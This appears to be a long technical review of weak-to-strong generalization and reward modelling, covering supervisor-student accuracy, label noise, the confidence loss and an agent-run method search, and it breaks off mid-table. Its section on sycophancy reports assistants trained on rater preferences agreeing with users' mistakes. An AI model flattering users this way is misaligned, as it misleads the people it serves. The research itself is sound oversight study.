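A student that beats its supervisor may owe some of its accuracy to the supervisor as well as to pretraining, because the supervisor also knows things the student doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two contributions. They paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's experiment. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceilings 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about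 0.46.

The researchers then looked at the test questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling disagreed:

| Question type | How often the student was right |
|---|---|
| Ceiling right, supervisor wrong | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, ceiling wrong | 42.2% |

Goel and colleagues argue that when the supervisor was wrong, the student's correct answers must have been elicited from its own knowledge. When the ceiling was wrong, they treat the student's correct answers as knowledge passed on by the supervisor. A student that answered correctly every question that either its supervisor or its ceiling got right would score 89.2%, about three points above the usual ceiling. The PGR would be 0.33 if measured against that higher limit.

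The evidence for elicitation is stronger than the evidence for transfer. If the questions have two possible answers, as they did in OpenAI's versions, the student must agree with either the supervisor or the ceiling when the two disagree. On questions where the supervisor was right and the ceiling wrong, the student therefore agreed with the ceiling 57.8% of the time. Some of its agreement with the supervisor on the other 42.2% may be due to chance. Two copies of a model trained on slightly different labels will disagree on questions they are unsure of, and the ceiling's mistakes are probably concentrated among such questions. Training a second ceiling with a different random seed would show how many of these questions a student can get right without help from the supervisor.

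Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The study's similarity measure corrects for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Similarity before training correlated at −0.85 with the gain from training. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant.

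They didn't test preference data, but their distinction is useful there. In a reward-modelling experiment, the supervisor, unlike the student, has trained on real human choices. It can therefore pass on some of what the raters like, while the student contributes a better understanding of the answers. The ceiling model has both advantages, since it has the student's pretraining and trains directly on the raters' choices.

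### Two explanations for a low figure

One explanation for OpenAI's 10% is poor elicitation, meaning that the strong student could tell which responses were better but the weak labels didn't bring out that ability. Burns and colleagues hold a similar view, and some of their results support it. When they first trained the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses, without using the raters' choices, the PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. On chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning, so weak labels can evidently hide an ability the student already has.

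*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sets out what the student must have for elicitation to work. Several earlier theories picture the student as a fixed pretrained network with a new head and assume that some setting of the head would reproduce the correct labels. Let $t$ be the correct labels, $w$ the weak labels and $s$ the student's predictions after it fits the weak labels as closely as its head allows. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

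$$\lVert s-t\rVert^2\le\lVert w-t\rVert^2-\lVert s-w\rVert^2$$

The double bars measure distance, using squared error in place of the usual loss. The left side is the student's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the part of the weak labels the student couldn't reproduce. The student gains because its hidden states can't represent some of the supervisor's mistakes. If they can't represent the correct labels either, the inequality may not hold. The paper's own analysis similarly concludes that without the relevant knowledge from pretraining, plain fine-tuning just makes the student copy the supervisor's systematic errors.

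The other explanation is that much of the gap comes from the raters' taste. Burns and colleagues don't propose it, but it follows from the kind of labels they used. The ground truth in preference data is a rater's choice, not a fact as in a science quiz, and that choice depends on the rater's instructions, the company's house style and personal habits as well as the quality of the response. A model can't get these from general knowledge, as in the earlier experiment with poems about the sun.

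Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". On preference data, the ceiling also includes what the strong model learned from the raters during the experiment. A low PGR could then arise even if elicitation worked perfectly. In these invented cases, the ceiling beats the supervisor by ten points:

| Case | Points that come from knowledge | Points that come from the raters' taste | Points the student recovers | PGR |
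|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | 10 | 0 | 2 of the 10 knowledge points | 0.2 |
| Perfect elicitation | 2 | 8 | Both knowledge points | 0.2 |

The PGR can even be low for a student with good judgment. On the invented test set in the first section, a perfect judge of quality matched only 72.5% of the labels. If the supervisor scored 70% and the ceiling 75%, a student that judged quality perfectly would have a PGR of only 0.5.

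Taste probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. The weak supervisor learned from the same raters, so it passes on the simpler parts of their taste, and the strong student may infer the rest from similar preferences in its pretraining text. In the experiments on label-free methods, Llama's base model agreed with majority votes on Alpaca about as often as a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. Some of OpenAI's language tasks also use human opinions as ground truth, such as the sentiment of a tweet or whether an excuse is reasonable. The difference may be that most people would agree on those opinions, while preference pairs often contain two acceptable answers.

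Public benchmarks also show that reward models adapt poorly to unfamiliar tastes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items built around differing user preferences. The best model picked the right response from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. This fits the taste explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because a model could also fail by misreading what the user wanted.

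### Experiments that would separate them

The clearest test would train the supervisor, student and ceiling on human preferences as before, with the student still learning from the weak labels, but score all three on pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains an error. If the student recovered most of the gap on these pairs but only 10% on the human preferences, taste would be the better explanation. A low PGR on both would suggest poor elicitation.

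The 2026 experiments with Qwen models suggest that elicitation can fail even when raters' preferences play no part. Most methods had PGRs of about 0.2 on math and code as well as on chat preferences, and the correctness of a math answer doesn't depend on taste. But the supervisors for math and code were trained on labels for those tasks, so the experiments don't show what a student learns about correctness from weak preference labels.

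A second test would train a strong model on one group's labels and evaluate it on another group's. If it does much worse than a strong model trained on the second group's labels, part of the latter's advantage comes from having learned that group's preferences. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern across datasets. Their weakly supervised students fell about 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, and only about 1.2 of those points were due to weak supervision. The rest remained when the strong model trained on gold labels from the original dataset. The datasets also differ in their prompts and response styles, so the shortfall does not reflect differences in taste alone.

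Burns and colleagues also looked for latent knowledge in the student's hidden states on some of the language tasks. A linear probe fitted to a base model's final hidden states with correct labels was 72% accurate, and full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted the probe with correct labels, the probe was 78% accurate. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the hidden states, although the fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

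The same procedure could work for a reward model. After training a student on weak preference labels, the researchers would freeze it and fit a new head to a few hundred human comparisons. If the new head came close to the ceiling, the student must already have represented most of what the raters wanted. This would show that training on the weak labels had failed to elicit that knowledge, but not whether the knowledge was about quality or taste, since a network can represent both. If the raters followed written guidelines, the researchers could then add these to the student's prompt. If the guidelines alone improved its judgments, that would suggest the student had lacked information about the raters.

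### Pretraining leakage

All these comparisons have a further problem, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. A student's pretraining text already contains human judgments, so the student has in effect seen examples of strong performance before the experiment starts. OpenAI's language tasks include SciQ, a set of simple science questions, and very similar questions probably appear in the pretraining data. That data also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. The student may therefore only need to recall something people have written, which is likely to be easier than using an ability that no one has demonstrated in text.

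The experiment is meant to predict what happens when people supervise a system more capable than themselves. Such a system would have no superhuman examples to imitate, and its knowledge might exist only in a form it had worked out for itself. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic. They expect leakage to help prompting even more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the model has seen similar text before.

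Leakage makes the low figure on preference data more surprising, since the student's pretraining data should have included many judgments of other people's answers. Most of these judgments may have expressed the opinions of internet users, while the test measured agreement with OpenAI's raters. That would be consistent with the taste explanation, but the low figure could also result from poor elicitation of a general sense of quality.

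In the replications with public datasets, the raters' choices themselves could also have leaked into the students' pretraining data. Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in 2022, well before Meta and Alibaba trained the student models that Le and colleagues used. If the pretraining text included those comparisons, a student might have memorized some of the raters' choices, and its PGR would then overstate how much it learned from the weak labels.

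To test whether weak supervision works without leakage, Burns and colleagues used models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. They then trained these models on labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The students still became much more accurate than AlexNet. A similar experiment on preferences would be hard to run, because any text collection large enough to pretrain a capable language model will include people's opinions of what other people wrote.

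## When a reward model copies its raters' errors

The students in OpenAI's experiment outperformed their supervisors because they did not copy some of the supervisors' mistakes. The harm from labeling errors depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, as when a rater presses the wrong button, and a reward model can average out a surprising number of them. Systematic errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, as when raters keep falling for the same fluent mistake, and a few of them can reverse its judgments.

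### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and chance then reverses a fraction $e$ of the recorded labels. A label in favor of A can come about in two ways. Either a rater chose A and the label survived, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or a rater chose B and the label flipped, which has probability $e(1-p)$. The recorded preference for A is therefore

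$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. Most labels still favor A, so a reward model that fits them perfectly also favors A, but by a smaller margin.

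| Share of labels reversed | Recorded preference for A (true value 0.9) | Score gap after a perfect fit | Labels needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column is approximate. Random errors at rate $e$ multiply the preference rate's distance from one half by $1-2e$. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the errors takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

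Random errors also shrink score gaps unevenly. With 20% of labels reversed, no recorded preference can exceed 80%, so no score gap can exceed 1.39. The gap shrinks by 71% for a pair on which 99% of raters agree, but by 40% for a pair on which 60% agree.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong, and notes that this rate can be identified only if it is below one half. An error rate of 30% produces the same labels as an error rate of 70% with the opposite preferences, so a developer has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

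### Systematic errors reverse the order

The formula also covers systematic errors if $e$ varies by kind of pair. The order then reverses on every kind where $e$ is above one half, however low the average error rate is. For example, if 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the errors reverse no pairs when they are spread evenly, but if they all fall on one kind of pair that makes up 5% of the dataset, they reverse every pair of that kind.

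In the average-speed example from the first section, suppose 70% of raters prefer the friendly paragraph with the wrong answer of 45 km/h. The loss is lowest when the wrong answer scores 0.85 points higher than the right one. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. Adding random errors wouldn't correct the preference either, because reversing a fifth of the labels at random would lower the 70% to 62%, which still favors the wrong answer.

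This reversal happens only if the network can recognize the pairs its raters misjudge. A network that can't distinguish them from the rest learns one rule for all pairs, and the raters' correct choices on the other pairs determine that rule. Larger networks can recognize more patterns, including patterns in people's mistakes. They also encode more right answers, so it isn't obvious whether a larger reward model will copy more errors or fewer.

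### Swapping labels on purpose

To simulate bad raters, researchers usually swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this protocol as standard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied it to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which include 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and from Gemma 2 2B, then tested them on pairs with the original labels.

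DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped. It was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to chance with 50% swapped. Earlier work that Wu cites also found that reward models were robust until random errors reached 30% to 40%.

The scores changed much more than the accuracy. The average margin between winner and loser halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The formula predicts that a perfectly fitted model's margin will halve at about 19% on pairs where raters agree nine times in ten, and at 25% on pairs where they are almost evenly split. Gemma's greater resistance may be due to its size, but the two networks also differ in design and training settings.

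Many individual verdicts changed as well. The model trained with 10% of the labels swapped picked a different response from the model trained on the original labels on 11% of the test pairs, and the model trained with 30% swapped did so on 20%. These changes can have little effect on accuracy because most are probably on close pairs, where either verdict is almost equally likely to match the label. Some would also have occurred without any swapping, since even reward models that differ only in their random seed give different verdicts on some pairs. As more labels were swapped, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swapped.

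Wu then chose which pairs' labels to swap instead of picking them at random. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He takes this as evidence that errors on ambiguous pairs, where people are most likely to make them, do the most damage. I would have expected swapping the clearest pairs to do more damage, because they should contain the most information about what raters want. The result needs replication before anyone bases a labelling policy on it.

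*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy over a wider range of error rates. Its labels record how strongly a rater preferred a response, on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3. The researchers replaced some of them with random values and trained a reward model from a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on example answers. A random value points to the wrong response three times in seven, which gives the second column below. The last two columns are accuracies in percent.

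| Labels replaced | Labels pointing the wrong way | RewardBench average | RewardBench's hard chat pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 63.6 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 54.8 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 44.1 |

When three quarters of the labels were random, the model still averaged 72% accuracy. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell only from 94% to 87%, but on the hard chat pairs it was close to guessing. Models seem to lose the finer distinctions first when labels contain random errors.

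The reward model in the last row, trained on entirely random labels, scored close to chance, even though the starting model must know something about good answers. In the prompting experiments described earlier, however, a single randomly labelled example was almost as good as a correctly labelled one. This is probably because a prompt contains words such as "True" and "better", whose meaning the network learned in pretraining. A new reward head has no such learned meaning, so some of the labels have to indicate which direction counts as good.

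The researchers also moved labels one step up or down the scale, choosing the direction at random. Even when they did this to every label, the RewardBench average stayed at 84.6%. A one-step error rarely changes which response the label favors.

### How many real labels are wrong

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be noisy. Wu recruited 50 people to compare responses, and they agreed with Anthropic's existing labels only 56% of the time. If both groups were equally noisy, each rater would differ from the typical choice about a third of the time, as if by random error.

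Wu's raters also had to explain their choices. On four of each person's twenty trials, the page showed the response they had rejected as though they had picked it. In 91% of these cases the rater didn't object, and some praised details of the response they had rejected. This suggests that people often hold these preferences weakly. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable, because a real pipeline records the choice before anyone asks for reasons.

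Label errors can also come from software. Wu describes a scoring bug in the synthetic dataset UltraFeedback. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

*RLTHF* (2025) tested whether a model could correct its raters. The model preferred the rejected response in 25% of Anthropic's comparisons and 20% of a set of summary comparisons. The researchers swapped all of those labels, then trained assistants directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Against an assistant trained only on example answers, the assistant trained on the swapped labels won 55.7% of the time, and the one trained on the original labels won 51.0%. On summaries, the swap raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The researchers conclude that the swap corrected more labels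 than it spoiled. However, a judge with the same preferences as the model would produce the same improvement, so the result depends on who judged the wins.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates the raters' error rate without any correct labels. It fits a reward model to four fifths of the comparisons and estimates the rate on the remaining fifth, because the estimate would be too low on the training data, where the model has already fitted some of the errors. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If most raters make the same mistake, the reward model will fit the mistake as if it were their preference, and the estimated error rate won't include it.

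### Strong students and their supervisors' mistakes

Some of a weak supervisor's mistakes are systematic, because it is a small network with limited abilities. Burns and colleagues found two signs that their students were learning these mistakes.

When a student model trained on OpenAI's preference data was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every pair once. Memorizing particular pairs can't explain the drop, because the student hadn't yet seen any pair twice. It seems to have first learned what the supervisor mostly got right and then started copying the supervisor's errors. When the two models were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

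Stopping training when accuracy was highest raised the PGR on preference data by about 5 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement on the usual 10%, though the team warns that picking the best point on a noisy curve slightly overstates the gain. On the language tasks the gain was about 15 points. But finding the best point requires correct labels, which the team acknowledges is cheating. A developer without them could stop when the student agrees most with the weak labels, but on the language tasks this gained only about 5 points instead of 15.

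Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, on preferences, chess and the language tasks, at every model size. If a supervisor is right on 65% of pairs, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those pairs. A student that agrees with it on more than 65% must share some of its errors.

The most hopeful finding is that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

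The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. With only two possible answers, a student that doesn't copy a wrong answer must give the right one, so copying fewer errors is the same as being more accurate on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. Larger students may copy less because the errors are hard for them to predict, or because they know more of the answers.

### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

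In the appendix, the team varies how predictable the errors are while keeping the number of errors the same. The first experiment used the hidden states that a mid-sized model produced for SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The student was a linear probe on the full hidden state, and the supervisor was a probe on only part of it, so the student could in principle reproduce the supervisor exactly.

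| Errors in the labels | Can the student predict them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those of a probe on part of the hidden state | Yes | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random, at the same rate | No | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a probe on 300 numbers, plus random errors | Only the probe's | Student about as accurate as the 300-number probe |

The third row shows both random and systematic errors. With enough labels, the random errors averaged out, but the supervisor's systematic errors remained.

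In a second experiment, the team started from correct labels on the language tasks and reversed enough of them to match the weak supervisor's error rate. They reversed labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the strong ceiling was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. The students' results varied widely even though the error rates were equal. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Long prompts are easy to recognize, and students learned errors on the longest ones much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Some preference labels probably contain similar errors, since a network can use answer length to predict the mistakes of raters who favor long answers.

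The team also added random noise to a weak supervisor's labels to make them harder to imitate. Students copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

In the last experiment, every question included a sentence giving the weak supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match its training labels just by reading that sentence, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With an added loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, PGR had been about 0.8 on the original tasks but was only 0.046 here.

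All of these tests used questions with correct answers, and the last was deliberately extreme. Still, they show that a student with the relevant knowledge may not use it at all if copying is easy enough.

### People are easier to predict than small models

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic because of a problem they call imitation saliency. Their student models were not pretrained to predict a much smaller language model's answers, whereas much of a future reward model's pretraining would have consisted of predicting what people write.

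Although their students copied less as they grew, larger networks won't necessarily copy fewer human errors. The students were trained on the errors of small models, and there is no particular reason for a larger network to represent those. Pretraining on more text should improve a network's knowledge of both the right answer and the popular wrong one, and the labels reward the popular wrong answer wherever raters are wrong.

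The earlier results on moral verdicts and political statements support the warning. Base models evidently represent human opinion clearly, and the political test used an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

So I would give the warning more weight than the size trend when the raters are people. The team suggests testing this by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results are similar. Children would make human mistakes, of a kind that probably appears in pretraining text, and adults could supply the correct answers. If larger students still copied fewer errors, that would be much better evidence than the results with small models.

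### A preference for agreement

The best-documented human error in preference labels is preferring answers that agree with the user. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a truthful one. It also found sycophancy in all five commercial assistants it tested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views.

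*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training against a reward model that has absorbed this liking affects an assistant. To a first approximation, training makes the assistant more agreeable if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that don't. To test for this gap, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") to factual questions, then compared the reward model's scores for an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The added belief resembles the sentence in OpenAI's last experiment, except that it comes from a user.

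A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the assistant. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's mistake, so the reward model scores it 0.85 points higher, and the assistant initially gives each answer half the time. Under the earlier formula for reward training, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant would agree with the mistake 70% of the time, like the raters. With $\beta = 4$, it would agree 97% of the time.

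Raters may be biased towards confident answers as well. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe assertive claims, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. This might help explain the Electoral College example in the first section.

Some of a reward model's faults don't come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human judges with four reward models, all trained on a version of the Skywork preference data. Each pair of responses included one that the researchers had altered to make it more agreeable, vague, jargon-filled or structured. The models preferred agreeable responses about as much as people did, as they would if they had copied their raters. They could also have learned from pretraining text that people enjoy agreement, with the labels only confirming it. But the models favored vague responses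 and jargon far more than the human judges did. Raters who don't share a preference can't have passed it on directly, so it must have come from the pretrained network or from training that extended some related preference too far.

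## Methods that use the strong model's own judgment to correct weak labels

With enough plain fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's labels, a strong student learns the supervisor's systematic errors as well as the task. Since 2023, researchers have tried to give the student's own judgment more weight by preparing the student before it sees any labels, mixing its predictions into the training targets, or correcting the labels first. These methods help only where the student's judgment is better than the labels.

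### Learning the responses before the labels

On preference data, Burns and colleagues got their best results by adding a training step that used no labels. An earlier experiment had shown that a language model trained to predict the text of unlabeled online reviews comes to represent their sentiment clearly. Burns and colleagues applied the same idea to the ChatGPT comparison data. They trained the student to predict the text of each conversation and every candidate response, then trained it on the weak labels as usual.

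The text included both the winning and losing responses, so this step gave no direct information about the raters' choices. It probably made the features that distinguish one chat response from another more prominent in the hidden states, so that the weak labels only had to indicate which features mattered. This step produced the 10-to-20-point rise in PGR mentioned earlier. It also improved models trained on the raters' own choices, so the team used it for the strong ceiling too, to keep the comparison fair.

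When the team also stopped training at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, the PGR reached 30% to 40%, competitive with the results on language tasks and chess.

Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from their text what a good answer looks like. Burns and colleagues compare this to pretraining leakage and suggest repeating the experiment with responses from weaker models only. Their students were also base models, and a checkpoint tuned on example answers may already have part of the benefit.

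### The confidence loss

The team's best-known method changes the training target. It mixes each weak label with the student's own current answer:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the loss used in the earlier weak-to-strong experiments. $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The method sets $t$ so that half of the student's probabilities in each batch exceed it. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

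Suppose the student gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, the supervisor gives it 30%, and the threshold is one half.

| $\alpha$ | Training target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 |

At the start of training, the target pushes the student to change its answers, but by the end it pushes the student to become more certain of the answers it already favors. Once $\alpha$ passes one half, which happens about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, a weak label can still lower the student's confidence on a question, but it can't make the target favor the opposite answer, however confident the supervisor is.

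With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, ideal early stopping added about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, as one would expect if the loss had already prevented most of the copying. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

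The gain on language tasks doesn't carry over reliably to reward models. Le and colleagues tried the loss on the six public preference datasets described earlier. The table shows the change in the student's pairwise accuracy, in points, compared with plain fine-tuning. For two of the Qwen students, the changes are calculated from the PGRs reported in the paper.

| Dataset | Llama student | Qwen student |
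|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | −3.8 | +0.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| RAIL | −2.4 | −0.3 |

The loss helped in six of the twelve cases, but the declines were larger than the gains. On average, students trained with it ended up 1.56 points below the ceiling, compared with 1.01 points for plain fine-tuning.

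The supervisors and students may have been too close in size. The students had five to eight times as many parameters as their supervisors, whereas the large gains at OpenAI came with a far wider gap. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a gain with models of similar sizes. The confidence loss beat the plain loss on 16 of 21 language tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$).

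The loss may also be a poor fit for preference data, whatever the size of the gap. A science question has one right answer, so pushing the student towards certainty is reasonable. But if 60% of raters would choose response A, the ideal prediction is 0.6, and a target built from the student's rounded answer pulls the student away from 0.6. The rounded answer also reflects the student's own preferences, which may differ from the raters' on matters of taste.

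### Labelling in several steps

Bootstrapping changes the source of the labels but not the loss function. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which relabels data for the next, up to the largest. Each model in the chain can correct some of the errors in the labels it was trained on. On chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes, and the largest students improved most. On preference data, bootstrapping gave no improvement.

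EleutherAI tried a version in which the student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy of the same model trains on the new labels. Two rounds did not consistently improve results on language tasks. EleutherAI also expects that many rounds would lead the student to whatever idea is most prominent in its hidden states, whether or not it relates to the task, which was also a weakness of the label-free methods.

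### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen and colleagues had AI agents carry out a much larger search. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model.

The preference labels came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test pairs came from the same datasets and from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The student was a pairwise judge that read both responses together and estimated the chance that response A was better, rather than a reward model that scores each response separately.

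Two of the researchers had first tuned four existing methods by hand, with the best PGR of 0.23 mentioned earlier:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on labels the supervisor was confident about;
- a label-free method based on the student's zero-shot answers, related in aim to ICM, the coherence search described earlier;
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

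Le and colleagues tested an approach similar to critic training, called SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label. SEAM students averaged 8.7 points below the ceiling on the datasets they were trained on. If the strong model's help affects the student only through the weak model's choice of label, a weak model that uses that help badly can make the labels worse.

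Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings with the others, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents had no direct access to correct labels. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without a starting direction soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training, though they still scored almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

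Five of the agents' methods have published pseudocode:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Finds a direction in the strong model's hidden states without labels, then favors weak labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Combines the base model's own choice with an estimate of how reliable each weak label is | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keeps the half of the weak labels that fit best with the strong model's hidden states | 0.75 |
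| MDL Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of pairs on which the student's loss fell least in a trial run | 0.62 |

The MDL Curriculum's PGR is about three times the best hand-tuned score, which is puzzling because it doesn't use the strong model to choose which labels to trust, and one of the hand-tuned methods also trained on confident labels. Burns and colleagues had found that keeping only the most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Unlike that method, the curriculum later returns to the discarded labels at a lower learning rate. Such details could matter a good deal, but some of the gap in PGR may come from the agents having many more attempts than the two researchers did.

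Overlap Density checks, for instance, whether pairs with similar hidden states have the same weak label. EleutherAI had already used similar tests on language tasks to drop the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the strong model's hidden states, and the resulting students did worse than those trained on all the labels. Some weak labels evidently do harm the student, as Lang, Huang and Li (2025) also report. Their *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes using weak supervision only where the student needs it. But harmful labels are hard to identify without correct ones to compare them with.

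### Weighing a label against the base model

EM Posterior keeps all the weak labels. For each pair, it uses the base model's own choice and the weak label to estimate the chance that response A is better, then trains the student on that estimate.

1. The program asks the base model which response is better, in several wordings and with the responses in both orders, and records how strongly it favors A each time.
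2. It notes how confident the weak supervisor is, how strongly the base model favors A on average, how much that varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features it estimates how often the weak label is right for that kind of pair.
4. It combines the base model's probability, the prior, with the weak label, using Bayes' rule.
5. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, then repeats the estimate with the student's predictions among the features. It does this twice.

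Suppose the base model gives A an 80% chance of being better, and a weak label that is right 70% of the time favors B. The label would favor B wrongly 30% of the time if A were better, and correctly 70% of the time if B were better. The chance that A is better is therefore

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3 + 0.2\times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

Plain fine-tuning on the same label, with the supervisor 70% confident in B, would train the student towards 0.30. After the correction, the target still favors A, but less strongly than the base model did. The result depends on how reliable the label is:

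| Reliability of the label for B | Corrected probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.31 |

A label that is right half the time leaves the probability unchanged, and a label outweighs the base model only when the label's reliability exceeds the base model's confidence. If the label with 70% reliability had favored A instead, the probability of A would have risen to 0.90.

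In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a loss whose target, like EM Posterior's, was proportional to the product of the weak and strong models' probabilities. In early tests on two language tasks, it beat plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the confidence loss. EM Posterior also estimates reliability separately for each pair, and in its first round it takes the prior from a frozen model that hasn't yet been trained on weak labels.

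That estimate is also where it can go wrong, because the program has no correct labels to check against. It has to infer the supervisor's reliability from how often the weak labels match the base model's predictions. Take 1,000 invented pairs on which the base model gives A a 90% chance, and suppose the weak labels favor A in 660 of them. Two quite different situations would produce these labels:

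| | Pairs where A is better | Supervisor's reliability | Labels for A | When the label favors B, chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
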